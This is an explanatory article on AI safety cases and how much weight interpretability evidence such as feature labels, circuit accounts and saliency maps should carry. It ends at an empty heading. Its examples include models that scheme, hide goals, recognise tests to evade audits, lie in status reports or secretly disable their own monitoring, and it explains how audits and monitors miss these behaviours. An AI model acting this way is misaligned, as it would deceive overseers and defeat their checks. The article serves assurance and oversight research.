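# What Weight Qualitative Interpretability Evidence Should Carry in AI Safety Cases

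## What safety cases are and what interpretability research shows

A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and developers of the most capable AI models have adopted the idea since about 2024. Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Many of its findings are qualitative, in the form of a coloured picture, a list of example texts, or a written account of how a model handles a few prompts, which a person reads and judges. Developers and reviewers now cite such findings when they argue about whether a model is safe. People disagree about how much weight the findings should carry, because each kind has failed some reliability tests.

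### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope specifies which version of the model the case covers, with which safeguards, for which users and for how long. The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results or expert judgements. Test reports or a checklist of good practice are not enough to make a safety case, because they don't explain why the results are enough. The developer bears the burden of proof, and a reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

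Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a notation with claims, arguments that link them, and evidence at the ends of the branches. Most steps also need a side-claim, a statement without which the conclusion would not follow. Here is an invented tree for one claim about a model:

- Claim 1: This model has no hidden harmful goal.
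  - Side-claim: A model with a harmful goal would either act on it in tests that offer the chance, or hide it during those tests.
  - Claim 1.1: The model does not act on a harmful goal in tests that offer the chance.
    - Evidence: results of several thousand test runs in simulated workplaces.
  - Claim 1.2: The model is not hiding a goal during those tests.
    - Evidence: an auditor looked through the features (internal patterns that seem to stand for concepts) active during the tests, and found none to do with concealment.
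    - Side-claim: If the model were hiding a goal, a feature for concealment would be active and the auditor would recognise it.

The top-level logic is sound, so all the doubt is about the side-claims and the evidence. More behavioural tests of the same sort would add little support for claim 1.2, because a model that hides its goal well passes them. Claim 1 therefore doesn't follow without the auditor's reading of the features. Published sketches have a similar structure. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which concerns a model trained by arguing in front of a judge, rests on four claims: that the model has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the model will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

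A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case, and Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a transcript in which the model secretly switches off its own monitoring. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the auditor having read only ten texts for each feature. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the auditor may have understood every feature correctly, but the method may have produced no feature for the relevant kind of concealment.

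*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety assurance researchers at the University of York, points out that in goal structuring notation, another common notation, evidence is a reference to data or results and never itself a claim. This rule matters a good deal for pictures and example texts. The list of texts on which a feature is active is evidence, but "this feature stands for concealment" is a claim that needs its own argument. The paper criticizes a published template for AI cyber risk because it attaches evidence to a claim with no argument in between.

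### Origins, and the move to AI

Safety cases come from the British nuclear industry. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Operators of nuclear sites must still produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), inspectors look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. The practice spread in response to accidents. After the chemical release at Seveso in 1976 and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals that operators had to show they had met. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) found safety cases in six British industries, including civil aviation and defence.

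In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, criticised "paper safety", the writing of safety cases to confirm what everyone already believes. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. AI has created a new way to produce paper safety. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that people can now generate documents that look coherent without anyone having understood the system.

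AI developers took up safety cases because nobody knew which rules to write. AI changes fast, and its developers hold most of the expertise. Buhl and colleagues argue that in such conditions it makes sense to let developers choose their methods and then require them to justify the result. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024.

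The first AI safety cases argued mainly from inability, claiming that the model was not capable enough to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expected this argument to stop working as models improved. Developers would then have to argue about what a capable model will do, and a model might adjust its behaviour to pass the tests, so they thought safety cases might increasingly need evidence from inside the model. Behavioural tests can fall short even for an inability argument. Barrett and Bloomfield also took part in an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers objected that the tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim concerned the absence of dangerous capabilities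 inside the model.

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that AI researchers, who justify safety cases by their record in other industries, have left out much of what those industries do. Most AI cases concern the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Their example argument, on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. By this criticism, the tree above would need a further branch on what might have produced a hidden goal in training and what the developer did to prevent it, and inspecting the finished model's features cannot provide the evidence for that branch.

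### Looking inside a model

Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. These numbers are the model's activations. Anyone with access to the model can print the list for the token "Tower" at layer 20, but the individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person.

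Combinations of a model's activations sometimes correspond to a recognizable concept. Suppose a researcher multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the total is high whenever the text is about Paris and low otherwise. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the researcher may interpret that direction as representing Paris. Researchers call a direction or unit with such an interpretation a feature.

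Models seem to pack more concepts into their activations than there are numbers to hold them, so the directions overlap and are hard to find by hand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, the d's are learned directions, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is present. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. Only a few dozen directions in a dictionary of, say, 100,000 might be active on a given token. For "Tower", the most active might be the directions for Paris, landmarks and metal structures, and the sum would still miss part of the activation. Training yields only numbered directions. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which direction 48,211 is most active and decides to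 call it "Paris".

Ablation and patching test what an activation causes. In ablation, the researcher removes part of the model's internal activity, for instance by setting the Paris feature to zero, and lets the model finish the sentence. If "Paris" becomes less likely, the feature contributed to that answer. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, she runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", copies the activation at the landmark's name, and inserts it at the matching place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Rome", information about the landmark passed through that place.

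A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation, and researchers often trace one by patching many components in turn. For the Eiffel Tower, researchers might describe a circuit in which early layers join the pieces of "Eiffel Tower" into one name, middle layers add the fact that it stands in Paris, and a later component copies "Paris" to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. This account is faithful to the extent that the model computes its answer this way.

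### Three kinds of qualitative evidence

These methods, together with older ones for image models, yield three kinds of finding that rest on someone's reading.

Pictures are the oldest kind of qualitative interpretability evidence. Some are synthetic images that excite one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Others are heat maps, which colour each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, by how much it seems to have influenced the output. A doctor might see that the map for a lung scan is brightest over the tumour and conclude that the model has detected the tumour. Researchers can make this finding quantitative by blanking out the brightest pixels in thousands of scans and comparing the drop in the model's score with the drop from blanking out random pixels. They can also plant a known cue in the images and count how often the map marks it.

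The auditor in the example tree relied on feature examples, which consist of a label and the texts on which the feature was most active. To score a label, researchers can give it to a second reader who has not seen the examples and ask them to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. These must include some texts where the feature is weak or inactive. The reader's hits and false alarms then measure how well the label predicts the feature's activity.

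Circuit accounts are qualitative explanations of a mechanism, usually worked out on a few prompts. To make such an account quantitative, researchers would ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and report how much of the model's performance remains on a large sample of prompts chosen by a rule fixed beforehand.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) lists such measures, including feature consistency, causal fidelity and the success rate of interventions. All of them would be an improvement, but they measure the quality of an explanation. The example tree needs the rate at which audits like this one find a hidden goal in a model that has one. That rate could be low even if the features had excellent labels.

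A qualitative finding can still count as evidence. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers and AI alignment researchers both accept qualitative arguments. A single odd feature may also lead an auditor to the right test.

### Admissibility and weight

The admissibility of qualitative interpretability evidence is easily confused with its weight. Evidence is admissible if it meets the minimum conditions for inclusion in a safety case. Its weight is how much it should then change confidence in a claim. Admissibility is a yes-or-no judgment, and reviewers can set the conditions before they see any results. They might require a record of which model version the auditor examined, enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, and a method that passes basic sanity checks. For example, if a method draws the same heat map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map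 is not evidence of what the trained network learned, even if it looks convincing.

The weight of evidence is a matter of degree and depends on the claim. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident before an audit that a model has no hidden goal, and that audits come back clean for 95% of models without a hidden goal and 80% of models with one, because such goals are hard to spot. By Bayes' rule, a clean audit raises her confidence to about 91.4%. If the audit missed only 10% of hidden goals, a clean result would raise it to about 98.8%. Her final confidence is above 90% in both cases, but she had most of it before the audit. For this reason, Barrett, Fox and colleagues measure weight by the change in confidence, either as the difference between the two probabilities or as the logarithm of their ratio. The two audits differ only in how often they miss a hidden goal, and a qualitative finding doesn't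 come with that rate.

They also show that new evidence adds most when, given what reviewers already have, it would be surprising if the claim were false. This is an argument for looking inside models. After a thousand behavioural tests, another adds little, while even a rough reading of the internals might add more, provided it would have come out differently had the claim been false.

Reviewers can weigh evidence without assigning it a number. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case judged probabilities too subjective to report and instead used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They graded the stealth tests as moderate confirmation that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in real use.

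A reviewer has to decide whether the evidence for a claim is strong enough. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method behind much of this work, calls for explicit measures of that strength. Once the evidence passes the threshold, the argument proceeds as if the claim were true. The threshold has to be high because small doubts add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked through a fragment of a cyber-risk case with only seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each.

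## How a finding about a model's internals supports or weakens a safety claim

Small doubts also add up between a single finding and the safety claim a developer bases on it. Suppose an auditor catches a model writing a false status report in a test. She finds a feature that is active while the model writes the report, and the texts that activate it most strongly are all about people lying, so she labels it "deception". The developer decides to monitor this feature in deployment and claims in its safety case that the monitor will catch every lie the model tells its operators.

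### From the finding to the claim

The claim follows only if five things are true:

1. The method reads something real. The feature reflects how the model works and is not an accident of the autoencoder's training.
2. The label is right. The feature stands for deception, and not for fiction, say, or quarrels.
3. The feature helps to cause the lies.
4. All of this holds on inputs the auditor did not examine, including those the model will meet in use.
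5. She has missed nothing relevant, such as a second way of lying that leaves the feature inactive.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Here the measured claim might be that the feature was active in 30 of 40 false reports, which few people would dispute. The useful claim is that the monitor will catch lies. They illustrate the gap with the US Army Air Force's decision about where to add armour to its planes in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But only surviving planes had been counted, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where they had fewer holes. The auditor has a similar problem because she measured the feature on lies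 that the tests had caught, while the developer wants the monitor for lies that nobody has caught.

The method used to find features may be misleading. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that many different dictionaries of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. One dictionary might have separate features for speech and music, while another might combine them. A high score for a feature's label could also be an accident, because automatic scoring can give high scores even on random structure.

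Labels can also be wrong. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game to draw out lies from 38 models. It also studied the features of two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in insider-trading scenarios. Features that automatic labelling had tied to deception failed tests of whether they were active when they should be and whether adjusting them changed the behaviour. However, the combined activity of many unlabelled features helped to detect compliance, which suggests that the activations held useful information and that the problem was with the labels.

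A correctly labelled feature may still have no effect on the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues sort causal evidence into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use refusals of harmful requests as an example:

- **Association:** an activation predicts whether the model will refuse. An earlier layer might represent something else, such as the topic, that affects both the activation and the refusal.
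- **Intervention:** a researcher changes the activation, and the model refuses more often. The change is then enough to produce refusals on the prompts she tried, but the model may normally refuse by another route.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model gave a harmful answer, a given change would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. Safety cases often need counterfactual claims, for example that the model would not have lied if the feature had been off.

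Findings about a model's internals often fail on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) that fail when the kind of input changes, and model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question. They also explain that an auditor can miss a difference entirely if her tools don't respond to it, just as she couldn't tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one by sight or weight and would need a magnet.

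Researchers often word their findings more strongly than the evidence allows. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Their count depends on a rule that assigns verbs such as "encodes" to levels of causal evidence. Many researchers use those verbs loosely, so the count measures loose wording more than false findings. Loose wording is still a fault in a safety case, because the reviewer has to accept or reject the claim as written.

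### Why one doubtful link limits the rest

Confidence that all five links hold is a product, in which each term assumes that the earlier links hold:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest term. If the reviewer puts the links at 95%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 90%, with causation the weakest, the product is 37%. Raising the first link, that the method reads something real, to 100% would increase the product only to 39%, while raising causation to 95% would increase it to 58%. The safety claim might still be true for other reasons, but then this finding doesn't support it.

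*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies the same rule to an argument that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case, and then take the system offline. Confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22% for the whole argument.

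Many claims depend on fewer links in the argument. Claiming that a model has a feature for deception requires showing only that the signal is real and the label is right, while claiming that this feature drives the model's false reports also requires showing causation.

### What a result does to the odds

To work out how far an audit should change her mind, a reviewer needs two rates. Sensitivity is how often the audit finds a hidden goal in a model that has one. The false-alarm rate is how often it reports one in a model that has none. Together they give the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if there is a hidden goal, divided by its probability if there isn't. Bayes' rule then says:

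odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99.

Suppose the reviewer starts with a 1% probability that the model has a hidden goal, and the audit has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1 = 7, which raises the probability to about 6.6% (odds of 7 to 99). A clean result has a ratio of 0.3/0.9, or one third, which lowers it to about 0.34%. Counting models gives the same answers. Of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the audit flags 70 of them, along with 990 of the 9,900 that have none. So 70 of the 1,060 flagged models (6.6%) have a hidden goal, as do 30 of the 8,940 that pass (0.34%).

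If the sensitivity were only 20%, a clean result would leave the probability at about 0.89%, close to where it began. This table shows the probability of a hidden goal after each result, with the same starting point and false-alarm rate:

| Sensitivity | After a finding | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 70% | 6.6% | 0.34% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

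In the bottom row, the audit flags faulty and sound models equally often, so neither a flag nor a clean result changes the estimated risk. The auditor's report of a clean result might read the same in all four rows, so the reviewer needs to know the audit's sensitivity to judge how much that result lowers the risk. Researchers estimate sensitivity by auditing models in which they have planted a known fault. If the reviewer knows only that sensitivity is between 20% and 70%, she can conclude only that the risk after a clean result is between 0.34% and 0.89%.

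About 14 in 15 flagged models have no hidden goal when the sensitivity is 70%. The finding still matters, because a developer willing to release a model at a 1% risk might not release it at 6.6%, and further tests could show whether the model has a hidden goal.

The starting figure of 1% is a judgement, and reviewers will differ on it. A reviewer who started at 10% would move to about 44% after a finding and 3.6% after a clean result. Reviewers with different starting figures can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so it helps to report the ratio separately.

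### Existence claims and absence claims

"A deception feature is active here" is an existence claim, so one good example can settle it. If the feature is real and its label holds up on new texts, it doesn't matter how many other features the auditor overlooked. The main risk is a false alarm, which she can reduce by checking that example more carefully. But the finding may not show much, since even a model that never deceives anyone needs some representation of deception to follow a detective story.

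No number of harmless examples can prove that a model has no hidden goal. An auditor may read 10,000 harmless features and miss the one that matters. The goal may also lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or be active only on inputs she never tried. She can establish that none of the features she read has a label related to concealment, but that doesn't establish that the model has no hidden goal, which is the claim the safety case requires.

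Examples can still raise confidence in an absence claim if they meet two conditions that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in *Pure Induction*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The generalisation must already have some probability from another source, and if it is false, there must be a real chance that the next example would fail to fit it. In an audit, the second condition means that each look at the model must have some chance of revealing a problem that exists. If a hidden goal could never show up in the features that an auditor reads, 10,000 clean readings would leave its probability unchanged.

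Aircraft engineers face the same difficulty with testing. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take around 115,000 years. Engineers avoid this by designing and checking the software in ways that give them good reason to believe it has few or no critical faults. If they are already 95% confident of this, then after a failure-free run they can expect the system to go about ten times as long again without a critical failure.

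Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence in a system requires near-complete understanding of how it works. Interpretability research might one day provide that for an AI model, but a few dozen labelled features do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out a model's internal mechanisms), treats the field as one layer of defence, not a guarantee of safety by itself. It also notes that deceptive behaviour hidden from ordinary tests can leave detectable signs inside a model, which is a reason to keep looking. Such a sign is evidence that the behaviour exists, so finding one can defeat a claim that the model is safe much more easily than failing to find one can establish that claim.

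### Two meanings of weight

Keynes and the statistician I. J. Good both wrote about the weight of evidence, but they meant different things by it.

Good worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war. In *Weight of Evidence*, he defines the weight of a piece of evidence E for a hypothesis H as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

W = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

Weights then add where ratios would multiply, and evidence against the hypothesis has negative weight. Turing used base-10 logarithms and measured weight in bans and decibans (tenths of a ban). Good thought a deciban was about the smallest weight a person could notice. On this scale, the reviewer's 1% is about −20 decibans. At 70% sensitivity, a finding adds 8.5 decibans and a clean result subtracts 4.8. At 20% sensitivity, a clean result subtracts only half a deciban, which is too little to notice by Good's estimate.

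Good also rejected the difference between two probabilities as a measure of support. An increase from 50% to 75% is the same size as one from 75% to 100%, but the second ends in certainty.

Keynes defined the weight of an argument as the amount of relevant evidence behind it, so new relevant evidence always increases the weight, even if it lowers the probability of the conclusion. He compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight in the first. Similarly, two reviewers might both put the risk that a model has a hidden goal at 1%, one after months of tests and audits and the other after reading a press release.

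Keynes was unsure how much practical use the idea of evidential weight had. It is often impossible to say which of two bodies of evidence is larger, and he saw no clear rule for when to stop collecting more. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* considers whether ranges of probability could measure weight. A safety case could at least report both how much the evidence changed the reviewer's confidence and how much evidence there was.

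### Confirmation measures and defeaters

Assurance 2.0 mostly uses weight in Good's sense. Assessors first ask how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite, using formulas called confirmation measures. One of these is Good's. Another, which Bloomfield and Rushby credit to Keynes, is the logarithm of P(C | E) / P(C), the probability of the claim after the evidence divided by its probability before. Although this measure is credited to Keynes, it measures a change in probability, not an amount of evidence.

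The choice between Keynes's and Good's measures matters for absence claims, which often start out probable. In the example above, a clean audit at 70% sensitivity raises the probability of "no hidden goal" from 99% to 99.66%. Keynes's measure gives only 0.003, because a probability of 99% has little room to rise. Good's gives 0.48, because the odds triple. To use Good's measure, the assessor must also estimate how probable a clean audit would be if the model did have a hidden goal, a step that is easy to skip when the features all look harmless.

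Assessors do not need exact figures. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale on which "neutral" stands for 50%, "confident" for 90% and "surprised" for 10%. Moving from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, which they call lukewarm. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not say what score is high enough. Graydon and Holloway, however, examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a whole safety case and found that slight changes to the examples could make all of them give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby respond by checking the logic first and using numbers mainly to compare parts of an argument. Their *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) argues that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

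They then look for defeaters. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the auditor labelled her feature using only the texts that activate it most strongly. The reviewer attaches that doubt to the label, and somebody tests the label on texts that activate the feature more weakly. If the label predicts the feature's activity there too, the doubt is refuted but stays on file. If it doesn't, the claim that rests on the label becomes unsupported, though not false, since the feature might still stand for deception. The developer then has to repair the argument, change the system, or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

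Developers have sometimes skipped this last step. Barrett and colleagues examined a published template for cyber risk and found an open defeater to the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. The template did not say whether the developer should fix the problem or accept it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes a similar criticism of Google DeepMind, which had listed important defeaters to its own argument but neither estimated the risks they left nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

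### Evidence that shares a cause of error

A developer with one clean audit might add a second, or combine the audit with clean behavioural tests, and multiply the likelihood ratios. Good's condition for doing this is that the two results are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Otherwise the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

combined ratio = P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not H, E₁)

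Agreement between two results is a problem when the methods behind them would agree even if both were wrong. Agreement alone is no reason for suspicion, since, as Keynes observed, one witness's report makes a similar report from another more likely because both saw the same event.

Suppose that behavioural tests and an audit of features each flag 70% of models with a hidden goal and 10% of models without one, and that neither flags the model being assessed. If their errors were independent, this result would be one ninth as likely for a model with a hidden goal as for one without, and a 1% risk would fall to 0.11%. But suppose the auditor examined the features during those same tests, and 15 of every 100 models with a hidden goal recognise a test and keep the goal inactive throughout. Both methods miss those 15, as would any other method applied to the same tests. Each method also misses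 15 of the remaining 85, independently of the other. Together they miss about 18 in 100 instead of 9, so the risk falls only to 0.22%, twice what it would be if all their errors were independent.

The shared cause may also lie in the tools. Bloomfield and Rushby model software testing in which engineers use one specification to derive both the program and the standard for judging its outputs. If the specification is wrong, both are likely to be wrong. In their example, which uses invented probabilities, a faulty program passed its tests 33% of the time, and this fell to 13% when the engineers first had to be confident that the specification was testable. A developer creates the same dependence by using one language model both to grade the behavioural tests and to label the features. Any kind of deception that this model fails to recognise will be missing from both sets of results.

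The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did not report numerical weights, partly because of this kind of overlap. They judged the case's stealth tests to be less independent than one would expect from the number of tests.

When the overlap between two strands of evidence is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying different assumptions about it. Two strands that each give 49% confidence in a claim give 74% together if they are independent. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. Strands of 95% and 90% would give 99.5% if they were independent, but a reviewer who can't establish independence should count on no more than the 95% from the stronger strand.

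## Heat maps and images of what a network detects

The first step in the auditor's argument is that the method detects something real, and some of the hardest tests of this claim have used images. Researchers call a heat map of an image a saliency map, and a synthetic image that activates one unit a feature visualisation. Both can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned.

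### Computing a saliency map

An image classifier computes a score for each possible class, such as "bird". The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score S with respect to the image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

One kind of heat map shows, for each pixel, how fast the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software calculates these values in one backward pass through the network, and the map colours the pixels with the largest values.

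Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and they can miss pixels that matter. Once the bird score has levelled off, a small change to any one pixel barely moves it, even if the pixel is on the bird's head. Researchers have developed many variants to deal with these problems:

- **Gradient × input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- **Integrated gradients** starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all zeros, moves in small steps towards the real image, and adds up the gradients along the way: E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.
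- **Guided backpropagation** alters the backward pass. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. At each ReLU, guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero, which gives a much cleaner picture.
- **Grad-CAM** works on the network's last convolutional layer, where each activation map covers the image in a coarse grid. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry patch of colour.

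For most images nobody knows what the correct map would be, so researchers often judged these methods by how good the pictures looked.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests that don't require a correct map for comparison. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

In the first test, they used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned remained. After each step they redrew the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

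For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

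| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Outline of the object stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but still marks most of the digit |

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. Their maps still showed a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and the maps stayed similar by measures that ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised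 the top layers. An analyst looking at the pictures could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

The maps from guided backpropagation closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model at all. Adebayo and colleagues explained how this can happen with a tiny network. It slides one 3×3 filter w over the image, passes the results through ReLUs, and adds them up to get the score. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

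∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running over −1, 0 and 1,

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a patch of plain sky, neighbouring ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Where the sky meets the bird, some are on and others off, and the gradient differs. The bird's outline therefore tends to appear in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

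People hope to see the bird's outline in an explanation of the answer "bird", so a heat map that shows this outline looks convincing whatever the network has learned.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Critics of the test accept that an explanation should depend on the model. They dispute what a failure shows about the method.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images for the earlier results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should mark it, and a correct map of an untrained one might too. They therefore built tasks where they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, each image joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the espresso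 for the trained network and marked the two photographs alike for an untrained one. Because they relied mostly on example maps, they showed that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but not how reliably it does. They also concluded that a test that both methods pass so easily may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. A common measure of similarity between two maps is close to its minimum when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which improves their scores. Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the layers above, so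 a faithful map should stay partly the same.

They also ranked the methods by blurring the regions each map marked most strongly and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the randomisation test. Blurring has its own weakness, since it produces images unlike those the network was trained on. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check that a map depends on the weights, not for ranking methods that pass.

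Their point about the lower layers can't fully explain the original result, because guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. Noise doesn't fully explain it either. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes much of the noise. Gradient methods did worse, as Binder's argument predicts, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. They also proposed a second version of the test, which randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more disordered.

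Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a paper on a new attribution method, runs it as one diagnostic among several and cites its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) records published results for each method. Guided backpropagation fails both tests and integrated gradients passes both, but the paper lists no randomisation results for LIME or SHAP, two of the most widely used methods. It also warns that results depend on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset, so a developer can't rely on a pass obtained on a different model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to interpretability in general. It proposes testing any finding against a randomised network as the null hypothesis, and calls passing this test a low bar. Later work has also applied randomisation tests to sparse autoencoders.

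### Does the map mark the right pixels?

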